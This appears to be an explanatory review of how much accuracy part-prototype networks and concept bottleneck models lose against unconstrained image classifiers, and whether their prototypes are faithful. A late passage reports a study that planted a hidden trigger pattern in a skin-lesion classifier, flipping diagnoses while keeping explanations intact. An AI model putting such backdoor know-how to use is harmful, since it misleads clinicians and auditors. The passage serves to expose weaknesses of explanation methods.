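# Accuracy gaps of prototype networks and concept bottleneck models on image and audio tasks

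## What is being compared, and what counts as an accuracy gap?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as 200 bird species. Nearly all accurate ones are deep neural networks, which are stacks of layers whose numerical weights come from training on labelled pictures. Sound classifiers often work the same way on a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's energy spreads over pitch and time. Most of such a network is its backbone, which turns the image or spectrogram into numerical features. A much smaller part then turns the features into a class. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on a large, general collection of images (pretraining) and adapt it to the task.

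An unconstrained network, or black box, is trained only for accuracy, so its intermediate steps don't have to make sense to anyone. Its features have no names, and a person cannot follow a decision through them. Some researchers instead build networks whose steps a person can check. These networks have less freedom, so one might expect them to make more mistakes. How many more depends a good deal on how the comparison is made.

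Part-prototype networks score each class by how closely parts of the input resemble prototypes, which are stored examples of parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and illustrated it with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network computes a weighted sum of such scores for every species and predicts the species with the highest total. A person can look at the prototypes and judge whether they resemble the bird.

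Given the same photograph, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) would first list named properties, or concepts, such as a red crown, a barred back and a long bill. A second, small classifier would then predict the species from that list alone. Since the image affects the prediction only through the list, a birder who sees that the model has the crown colour wrong can correct that entry and get a new prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into a CBM.

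The more common practice is to train an unconstrained network and explain it afterwards. One method is a saliency map, which highlights the part of the image that the network relied on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows the weakness of this method with a photograph of a husky, for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Another method is to look for concepts in the trained network with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the network's features. When Koh and colleagues tried this on birds, the probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, against 3% for the CBMs. Even when a probe predicts a concept correctly, the network may not have used that concept. Explaining a network afterwards has the advantage of leaving its accuracy unchanged, so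 there is an accuracy loss to measure only in models with built-in restrictions.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Many researchers have assumed that interpretable models are less accurate. Concept-based models for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them, and Koh and colleagues trace the perceived trade-off to this. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the work on explaining networks through this programme. Gunning and Aha's graph puts deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. A more recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), repeats the picture.

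Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's inventors, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. One of her main criticisms is of an earlier version of the DARPA graph, which has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The evidence for her view comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the models, they were able to correct the data, which improved performance by more than the difference between algorithms. In criminal justice, a three-rule list using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score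 that uses more than 130 factors.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small distance of the best. This set may be large, because a finite dataset is not enough to identify a single best model. If it is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that is interpretable as well as accurate.

This argument is weaker for images and sound. Rudin infers that Rashomon sets are large from the fact that very different algorithms often perform similarly, but concedes in an appendix to the same paper that the choice of algorithm does affect performance on pixels and sound files. Rudin also accepts that a good interpretable model may exist but be hard to find. For vision, that leaves the empirical claim that prototype networks have so far been about as accurate as the networks they derive from.

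The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because Rudin denies only that a trade-off *must* occur, and allows that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates the position as a trade-off between interpretability and specialist work, and quotes particle physicists who expect to lose performance. Newer evidence from outside vision is mixed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model that a person can read. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study that found a limited loss of performance on 16 drug-research tasks and another, on public policy, that found no direct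 trade-off. These results suggest a small loss in some places and none in others, but they don't transfer to photographs of birds.

### Three baselines

The accuracy gap is a subtraction:

accuracy gap = accuracy of the unconstrained baseline − accuracy of the interpretable model

Accuracy gaps are given in percentage points, and a negative gap means the interpretable model was more accurate. Choosing the baseline is the difficult part, and researchers use three different ones.

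A matched baseline has the same backbone, data, image preparation and training effort as the interpretable model, but not its restriction. It is usually the same backbone trained end to end, so that all its weights can adapt to the task. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which studies prototype networks that combine images with genetic data, reports three such pairs for its image models. It uses balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. The black box scored 84.01% against ProtoPNet's 80.47% with a DenseNet-161 backbone, 78.32% against 79.06% with ResNet-50, and 70.05% against 72.36% with VGG-16. Within one experiment, the gap ranged from 3.5 points in the black box's favor to 2.3 points in ProtoPNet's, so a single matched pair is weak evidence.

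Work on CBMs often uses a linear probe on a frozen backbone, meaning one whose weights stay as they were while the probe trains. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the gap this way. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of everyday images, their probe on a ResNet-50 reached 91.30% and a CBM on the same features 85.47%, a gap of 5.8 points. The CBM learned its concept scores from a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. With a different vision-language model in that role, the CBM reached 90.12% and the gap shrank to 1.2 points. A gap of this kind tells us how much is lost when existing features have to pass through concepts. It can understate what a user gives up, because end-to-end training often beats a probe. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), a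 linear probe on the visual features of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored 79.77% on bird species, while the fine-tuned model scored 85.60%. An interpretable model at 78% would have a gap of under 2 points by one standard and over 7 by the other. (The fine-tuned model includes a language model, so the two figures differ in more than training.)

The third baseline is the best model available, whatever its design. On whole bird photographs, Chen and colleagues list an unconstrained network at 84.1%, against 80.8% for their own combination of ProtoPNets. The most accurate model in their list reached 86.5%, though it is not a pure black box, since it shows which parts of the bird it attends to. By 2020 specialist models had reached about 89%, according to the comparison in *H3Former* (2025). The gap from the best model is the one that matters to someone who only wants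 to identify birds. But it also reflects every other difference between the systems, so the matched baseline is a better measure of how much accuracy is lost to interpretability itself.

Points can mislead too, since their weight depends on where one starts. A fall from 96% to 94% takes the error rate from 4% to 6%, which is half as many errors again. A fall from 70% to 68% is also 2 points, but errors rise only from 30% to 32%, or by about 7%. The CBM results of Tapli and colleagues show the same effect:

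| Case | Baseline accuracy | Interpretable model | Gap (points) | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, high accuracy | 96% | 94% | 2 | 50% |
| Worked example, lower accuracy | 70% | 68% | 2 | 7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.8 | 67% |
| Places365 | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.9 | 23% |

The gap on Places365 is twice as large in points, yet the proportional rise in errors is about a third of that on ImageNet-100.

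### The birds, and three other datasets

Most of the measurements for both kinds of model come from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds 2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. The task was very hard at the time, and their baseline classified only 10.3% of uncropped photographs correctly. The usual split keeps 5,794 images for testing.

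CUB is useful here because of its extra labels. Each photograph has a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes. Crowd workers marked the attributes by answering 28 questions, such as which of 15 colours the belly was. Five workers located each part, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, marked the attributes of each image and recorded how certain each answer was.

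These are instance-level labels, which record what somebody marked for that particular photograph. Koh and colleagues found them noisy and replaced them by majority vote with class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, leaving 112 of the 312. Most later work on CBMs uses this version. The vote removes slips by individual workers, but it also erases real differences between males and females or between young and adult birds, and marks a leg colour as present when the legs are out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. A "concept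 accuracy" on CUB therefore means little unless the reader knows which set was used.

Three other image datasets recur. Stanford Cars has 196 car models, and *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025) gives a split with 8,041 test images. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and ImageNet is also the usual dataset for pretraining. Places365 has 365 kinds of scene. ImageNet and Places365 are both used to test CBMs at scale, as in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026).

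### What makes a comparison unequal

On CUB, cropping photographs to the bird raises accuracy by more than many of the gaps discussed here. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on both whole and cropped photographs, and with three different backbones the cropped version was 4.4 to 5.8 points more accurate. Their largest loss against a matched baseline was 3.5 points. A cropped prototype network compared with an uncropped black box could therefore seem to lose no accuracy.

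Ensembles have a similar effect. The three whole-photograph ProtoPNets scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% separately, and 80.8% when the researchers added their outputs together. Unconstrained networks can also gain from ensembling, so a fair comparison would set an ensemble of ProtoPNets against an ensemble of unconstrained networks.

Extra parameters and extra training are harder to spot. ProtoPNet adds two convolutional layers and a prototype layer to its backbone. The CBM of Tapli and colleagues has a two-layer concept predictor, while the probe it is compared with has a single layer. Their final classifier also learns to imitate the probe's outputs, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 82.27% to 85.47%. This is a legitimate method, but the gap would have been 9 points without it. Rudin complains more generally that authors tune their own method carefully and the baseline poorly, which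 creates an illusion of large differences between algorithms. In a paper that proposes an interpretable model, the same habit makes the accuracy gap look smaller than it is.

Differences in pretraining probably distort comparisons across papers more than anything else. In *Rethinking the Fully Hyperbolic Vision Transformer in Polar Coordinates* (2026), an ordinary network that started from a stronger pretrained checkpoint beat the paper's new design by 3.1 points on CUB, and the paper attributes the difference to the checkpoint. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 84.39% on CUB for a CBM built on DINOv2, a large modern backbone, and compares it with 74.31% for the older Label-free CBM. It is unclear how much of that ten-point difference comes from the backbone. The figure for Label-free CBM also varies between papers. Cagliyan et al. (2026), in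 *Caption Bottleneck Models*, list it at 58.6% on CUB, a number copied from a different paper and presumably obtained with a different backbone.

Caltech warns on the CUB download page that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet's, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images. Models may not share this advantage unless they use the same pretrained backbone.

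## How much accuracy do part-prototype networks lose on images?

In its inventors' tests on birds, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than a matched baseline, and with some backbones it was more accurate. Another group later measured gaps of up to 4.3 points on cars and removed most of that loss by redesigning the network. These results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from backbones that are small and old by today's standards. In 2025 a third group retrained three prototype networks under one protocol and got much lower accuracies on birds than those published.

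### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which builds its features by sliding small filters over the image. Chen and colleagues used six such networks, called backbones, from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families (the number in a name such as ResNet-34 counts the layers). They kept the convolutional part, pretrained on ImageNet, and added two convolutional layers. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the output is a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each of the 49 lists describes roughly one patch of the photograph.

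A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can compare it with any patch. Every species has 10 prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for CUB. For each prototype, the network does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each patch, by adding up the squared differences between the two lists.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
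3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and drops the rest.

The score for a class is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities. The softmax function then converts the 200 class scores into probabilities.

With ε = 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype has d² = 0 and a similarity of log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. The similarity falls fastest near zero, halving to 4.6 at d² = 0.01. At d² = 1 it is log(2/1.0001), or about 0.7. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With this ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3.

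### Training, and what it may cost

Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone, the added layers and the prototypes together. The weights in the class score stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The training minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or hesitant classifications, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms count:

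- Clst (clustering) = the average, over training images, of the smallest d² between any patch of the image and any prototype of its own class
- Sep (separation) = minus the average, over training images, of the smallest d² between any patch of the image and any prototype of another class

Clst is low when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its class. Sep is low when all patches of every training image are far from the prototypes of other classes.

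After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not exactly match any real photograph, so there is no image to show a person. The second stage, prototype projection, replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, and that patch then serves as the prototype's picture. The third stage changes only the weights in the class score, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and other classes towards zero. This is meant to make the network recognise a bird by what it resembles and rely less on ruling out other species.

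Several of these steps may cost accuracy:

- The added layers compress the features. A ResNet-152 supplies 2,048 numbers per position and ProtoPNet keeps at most 512.
- Taking the maximum discards where a part appeared and how often. This may be less of a handicap than it sounds, since an ordinary ResNet averages its features over all positions and loses their arrangement too.
- The clustering and separation terms make the training serve tidy prototypes as well as accuracy.
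- Projection moves the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to them.
- The penalty in the last stage removes most of the negative evidence. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy, presumably because the fixed weights of 1 and −0.5 were only a rough starting point.

They also proved a limit on how much projection can change the class scores. If each class has m′ prototypes and projection moves them only a little, with a number δ between 0 and 1 setting how far, the score of the correct class can fall by at most m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. A correct prediction therefore survives if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice this limit. With 10 prototypes per class, the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1 for any δ, so the guarantee only covers images where the correct class leads by about 14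 or more. This is a demanding condition, because a perfect match with one prototype adds only about 9 to the score. Experiments are needed to measure how projection affects predictions with smaller leads.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues trained each backbone with and without the prototype layer on the same set of bird photographs, augmented with altered copies. They cropped the training and test photographs to the bird using the bounding boxes that come with CUB. The figures are averages over three runs.

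| Backbone | Matched baseline | ProtoPNet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the baseline on both VGG networks and less accurate on all four ResNets and DenseNets, where it lost a little over 2 points on average. The VGG baselines were by far the weakest, so they had more room for improvement. The best baseline, ResNet-34, reached 82.3%, and the best ProtoPNet, built on DenseNet-121, reached 80.2%, a gap of 2.1 points. Results varied little between runs (the standard deviations were 0.4 points or less), but with 5,794 test images each accuracy also has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap for DenseNet-121 could be zero.

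On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy within 3 points of the baseline. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) quotes their DenseNet-121 result as 86.8%, against 89.7% for the baseline, a gap of 2.9 points.

To compete with the best models of the time, the ProtoPNet paper added up the class scores of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. On cropped birds this ensemble reached 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a network without prototypes that also used bounding boxes. On cars an ensemble with the same three backbones reached 91.4%, against 91.3% for B-CNN and 92.8% for MA-CNN, the most accurate model in the comparison. A system made of prototypes could therefore get close to the state of the art in 2018. But the ensembles combined three networks while their competitors were single networks, and a person has to follow 6,000 prototypes in the bird ensemble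 instead of the 2,000 in one ProtoPNet.

### Retraining ProtoPNet, and a more accurate successor

The bird figures have held up fairly well when others retrained the model with a similar setup. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, mainly studied whether prototypes mean what they seem to mean, but they also got 79.58% with ResNet-34, slightly above the original 79.2%. Their VGG-19 version reached 76.39%, 1.6 points below the original, and 79.24% with batch normalization, which rescales features during training.

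Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, retrained ProtoPNet and the baselines on all six backbones to compare them with a new network, TesNet. They used cropped images for both datasets.

| Backbone | Birds: baseline | Birds: ProtoPNet | Birds: TesNet | Cars: baseline | Cars: ProtoPNet | Cars: TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
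| VGG-16 | 73.3% | 77.2% | 81.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.7% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.2% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1% | 80.8% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 92.6% |

The retrained bird ProtoPNets all have accuracies within 1.2 points of the originals. The baseline accuracies also changed, so some gaps changed by more than that. The gap grew from 0.3 to 2.8 points with DenseNet-121 and shrank from 3.5 to 1.6 with ResNet-152. A published gap therefore seems to be uncertain by about 2 points, even with the same dataset, backbone and method.

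ProtoPNet lost more accuracy on cars here than in the original experiments. The loss was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points with the ResNets and DenseNets, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported at most 3. For DenseNet-121, the gap grew mostly because the baseline scored 92.0% instead of 89.7%, while ProtoPNet improved by only 0.9 points. With ResNet-152, the error rate was 7.2% for the baseline and 11.5% for ProtoPNet, which is 60% more mistakes.

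TesNet keeps ProtoPNet's general plan, including 10 prototypes per class and projection onto real training patches. The main change is that it compares a patch with a prototype using the inner product instead of a squared distance. The inner product multiplies their two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. TesNet also adds a training loss that keeps the 10 prototypes of a class at right angles to each other, so that they don't all describe the same part, such as a wing. A second new loss pushes the prototype sets of different classes apart.

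On birds, TesNet beat its baseline with every backbone, by 0.6 to 8.0 points. On cars, it beat the baseline by 2 to 3 points with the VGG networks, but with the other backbones it ranged from 1.7 points below the baseline to 0.1 above. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses on cars to skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers in ResNets and DenseNets, but they didn't test this explanation.

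Wang and colleagues tested which of their changes mattered. Without either of its two new losses, TesNet was already 1.8 to 4.4 points more accurate on birds than the retrained ProtoPNet. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new similarity measure, which suggests that ProtoPNet lost accuracy more through a poor choice of measure than through using prototypes. The loss that pushes classes apart added another 0.7 to 2.4 points. The loss that keeps a class's prototypes distinct mainly helps people reading the model's explanations, and its effect on bird accuracy ranged from a 0.7-point gain to a 1.3-point drop. On cars, it lowered accuracy by up to 1 point, while class separation raised it by up to 2.2.

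TesNet is the best evidence from this period that prototype networks need not lose accuracy against a matched baseline. However, the baselines were plain fine-tuned networks, and the best single TesNet, at 84.8% on birds, was still less accurate than the specialist models of the time.

### Networks with fewer prototypes

Two thousand prototypes are too many for anyone to read, so several successors tried to reduce the number. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranged prototypes in a binary decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype and splits the image's weight between two branches. A share exp(−d) goes right and the rest goes left, where d is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch in the image, so a perfect match goes entirely right. Each leaf holds a probability for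 every class. The prediction is the average of the leaves' probabilities, weighted by the share of the image that reaches each leaf.

After training, Nauta and colleagues removed the leaves that favoured no particular class and the branches that had become unnecessary. This left about 202 of 511 prototypes for birds and about 195 of 2,047 for cars. Accuracy was 82.2% on birds and 86.6% on cars. When the tree was too small, with 127 prototypes and only 128 leaves for 200 bird species, accuracy on birds fell to 41.8%.

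A person can also read the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions and follow only the most probable path. That takes about 8 prototypes per bird and lowers accuracy by 0.01 points. Projection can lower accuracy in principle, but in this network accuracy went from 82.192% to 82.199% on birds and didn't change on cars, because training had already brought the prototypes almost exactly onto real patches.

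It is harder to say how much accuracy the tree as a whole lost, because Nauta and colleagues trained no matched baseline. They compared ProtoTree, which used ResNet-50, with a published ProtoPNet that used the smaller ResNet-34 and scored 79.2% on birds and 86.1% on cars. For birds, they also pretrained ProtoTree's backbone on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, which must have helped. But they tested on uncropped bird images, which are harder to classify. On cars, both models used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, and ProtoTree's lead was only half a point.

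In the same comparison, an unconstrained model reached 93.8% on cars, 7.2 points more than a single ProtoTree, which made more than twice as many errors. An ensemble of five trees reached 87.2% on birds and 91.5% on cars with about 1,000 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues conclude that their work "questions the existence of an accuracy-interpretability trade-off". The ensemble's result on birds gives this conclusion some support, more than the car results do.

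ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets classes share prototypes. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), each class has a few slots, and each slot starts as a mixture of all the prototypes in a shared pool. During training the mixture narrows until the slot holds a single prototype. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the image from its maximum, so a prototype that matches everywhere, such as a plain patch of sky, gets a low score.

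The clearest comparison with an unconstrained network comes from *This Looks Like Those*, which modifies part-prototype networks so that each prototype stands for a group of similar training patches and a person sees several examples of it instead of one. With this change and only 195 prototypes, ProtoPool reached 90.4% on cars with DenseNet-161. The unconstrained baseline was 2.1 points higher, at 92.5%, and ProtoPNet reached 89.5% with ten times as many prototypes. On DenseNet-121, the same change raised ProtoPNet's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.4% and cut its gap from 2.9 points to 1.3. Both baselines came from earlier papers, so these gaps are less reliable than ones from models trained side by side.

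Deformable ProtoPNet, also from 2022, aims to improve accuracy by splitting each prototype into several smaller pieces that can shift relative to one another, so that the prototype can still match a bird or a dog in a different pose. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists its accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, as 86.5%, compared with 79.7% for ProtoPNet. This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how far either model is from the accuracy of an unconstrained network.

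PIP-Net, published by Nauta and colleagues in 2023, treats each channel of the backbone's output (each position in a patch's list of numbers) as a prototype. Softmax makes the channels compete so that each patch belongs mostly to one of them. Part of the training compares two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and penalises the network if it assigns matching patches to different prototypes. The weights in the class score cannot be negative, and the training favours using few of them. PIP-Net has no separate prototype lists to replace, so it needs no projection, which removes one place where accuracy could drop.

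### The 2025 re-evaluation

Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under one protocol to compare them on more equal terms. All three used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 × 7 feature map. The bird and car images were cropped.

The original studies split their data about equally into training and test images, with no separate set for choosing settings, which can make results look too good. Schlinge and colleagues set aside 30% for testing and split the remaining 70% into four parts. They trained each model four times, each time using a different part to check the settings and the other three to train. They tuned the learning rates and schedules with 50 trials per dataset.

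Besides birds and cars, they used two animal datasets. NICO has 10 kinds of animal, and they split it so that the test images had different backgrounds from the training images. On Animals with Attributes 2, the task was to predict 49 visible attributes instead of one class. The last column below counts a prototype as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that photograph.

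| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | Prototypes for birds | Active per bird photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 858 | 68 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate of the three models on every dataset and had the fewest active prototypes on birds. Its lead was 3.8 points on birds but only 1.4 on the ten animals of NICO, where all three did well. On the attribute task it got 62.4%, against 46.3% for ProtoPool and 43.9% for ProtoPNet. ProtoPool was less accurate than ProtoPNet on birds and slightly more accurate on cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that cars share simple parts such as tires, while bird species share more complex features.

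They also removed ProtoPNet's background prototypes, as its inventors had recommended. This took out about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Schlinge and colleagues changed the training, so they didn't expect to reproduce the published figures. They report a shortfall of 5–10% for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and 8% for PIP-Net. The original ProtoPNet paper has no ResNet-50, but its ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 versions reached 79.2% and 78.0% on birds, about 8 to 9 points more than in Schlinge and colleagues' tests. On cars, the published ResNet-34 result is only 3.5 points higher. The 8% for PIP-Net presumably refers to birds, because adding 8 points to its car result would make it as accurate as the best unconstrained models. Its published bird accuracy would then be near 82%.

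For ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, Schlinge and colleagues blame two changes. They had shortened the prototypes from 256 numbers to 128, and they had adjusted only one of the training losses for classes with few images. For PIP-Net, they blame the coarser feature map, which had 7 × 7 positions instead of the original 28 × 28. They don't test these explanations separately. The prototype length explanation is doubtful, because TesNet used only 64 numbers per prototype with its ResNets and still reached almost 83% on birds, though with a different similarity measure.

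A shortage of training images isn't the reason either. The tuning runs trained on three quarters of 70% of CUB, which is 52.5%, or about 6,200 photographs, slightly more than the usual 5,994. The amount of training may have mattered more. The tuning runs made 100 passes over those photographs, or about 620,000 images. In the TesNet experiments, Wang and colleagues had 1,200 altered copies per species, so a single pass covered 240,000 images.

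Two other groups with setups closer to the original came within 2 points of the original bird results, so the low figures probably mean that these networks are sensitive to how people train them, not that the 2018 results were wrong. An unconstrained ResNet-50 might have lost several points under the same conditions. Schlinge and colleagues didn't train one, so their results don't measure the accuracy gap for any of the three models.

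## Do the prototypes of an accurate network show what they seem to show?

A small accuracy gap matters little if the prototypes don't explain the decision. A reader of a ProtoPNet explanation has to assume that a patch scores highly because it looks like the prototype, and that the score came from the highlighted part of the photograph. Either assumption can be wrong. Training shapes the network's features to separate the classes, so patches that the network matches may not look alike to a person. The features of a patch can also depend on far more of the photograph than the explanation highlights.

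### Similarity that people can't see

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to make ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of a bird in a photograph. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people barely notice. In their examples, the network still predicted the correct species, but the best match for the head prototype moved to the stomach or another wrong place.

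They tested this on the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs, counting a success if they could move the best match of at least one prototype. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Moving one match out of five is an easy criterion to meet, and similar noise causes errors in ordinary networks too. The result proves that a high score doesn't guarantee resemblance, but it doesn't measure how often resemblance is missing in unaltered photographs.

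Their other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. They saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEGs and left the other 100 species alone, as if the pictures had come from two sources. The ResNet-34 version scored 82.1% on test photographs treated the same way, but only 46.1% on the original ones. It had evidently learned to tell species apart by traces of compression. The explanations still displayed heads and wings, so a reader could not have learned about the compression from them.

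In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them all to one another. After training the network on CUB, they searched Stanford Cars for the patch most similar to each prototype, swapped it in and fine-tuned the network. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB.

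| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy when it classified birds by their similarity to cars. In one explanation, the eye of a least auklet matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Accuracy was only 68.6% to 77.1% when Baniecki and Biecek ran prototype projection on car photographs without the careful search. Anyone who looked at whole prototype images would notice the cars, but the experiment still rules out the common inference that prototypes must be meaningful because the network is accurate.

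Baniecki and Biecek describe a more practical danger in the same paper. They trained PIP-Net to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping its explanation much the same. With one backbone, the pattern changed 91.0% of predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. An attacker would need access to the training, but checking the accuracy or looking through the prototypes would not reveal the tampering.

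### Highlights in the wrong place

A score is well grounded if it depends on the part of the image that a person would check for it. The way ProtoPNet draws its highlights doesn't establish good grounding, though the highlights suggest it. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the smooth shading between grid cells is probably a product of the enlargement.

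The box would be accurate if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. The pixels that can affect a cell are called its receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the receptive field is the entire image in most backbones used for these networks. The smallest they found, in VGG-19, covers about 70% of the image.

That only means that distant pixels *can* matter. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much those pixels matter. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew its box, this time around the top 10% of values. They searched for changes outside the box that would lower the score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, no such change would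 work.

| Network (ResNet-34) | Average fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

These are close to worst cases, because the search is designed to find the most damaging changes. Natural differences in background presumably matter less. TesNet's scores barely changed, and they were just as steady when Sacha and colleagues trained it without its special losses. They suggest that this steadiness comes from measuring similarity with the inner product, which also seems to explain much of TesNet's advantage in accuracy.

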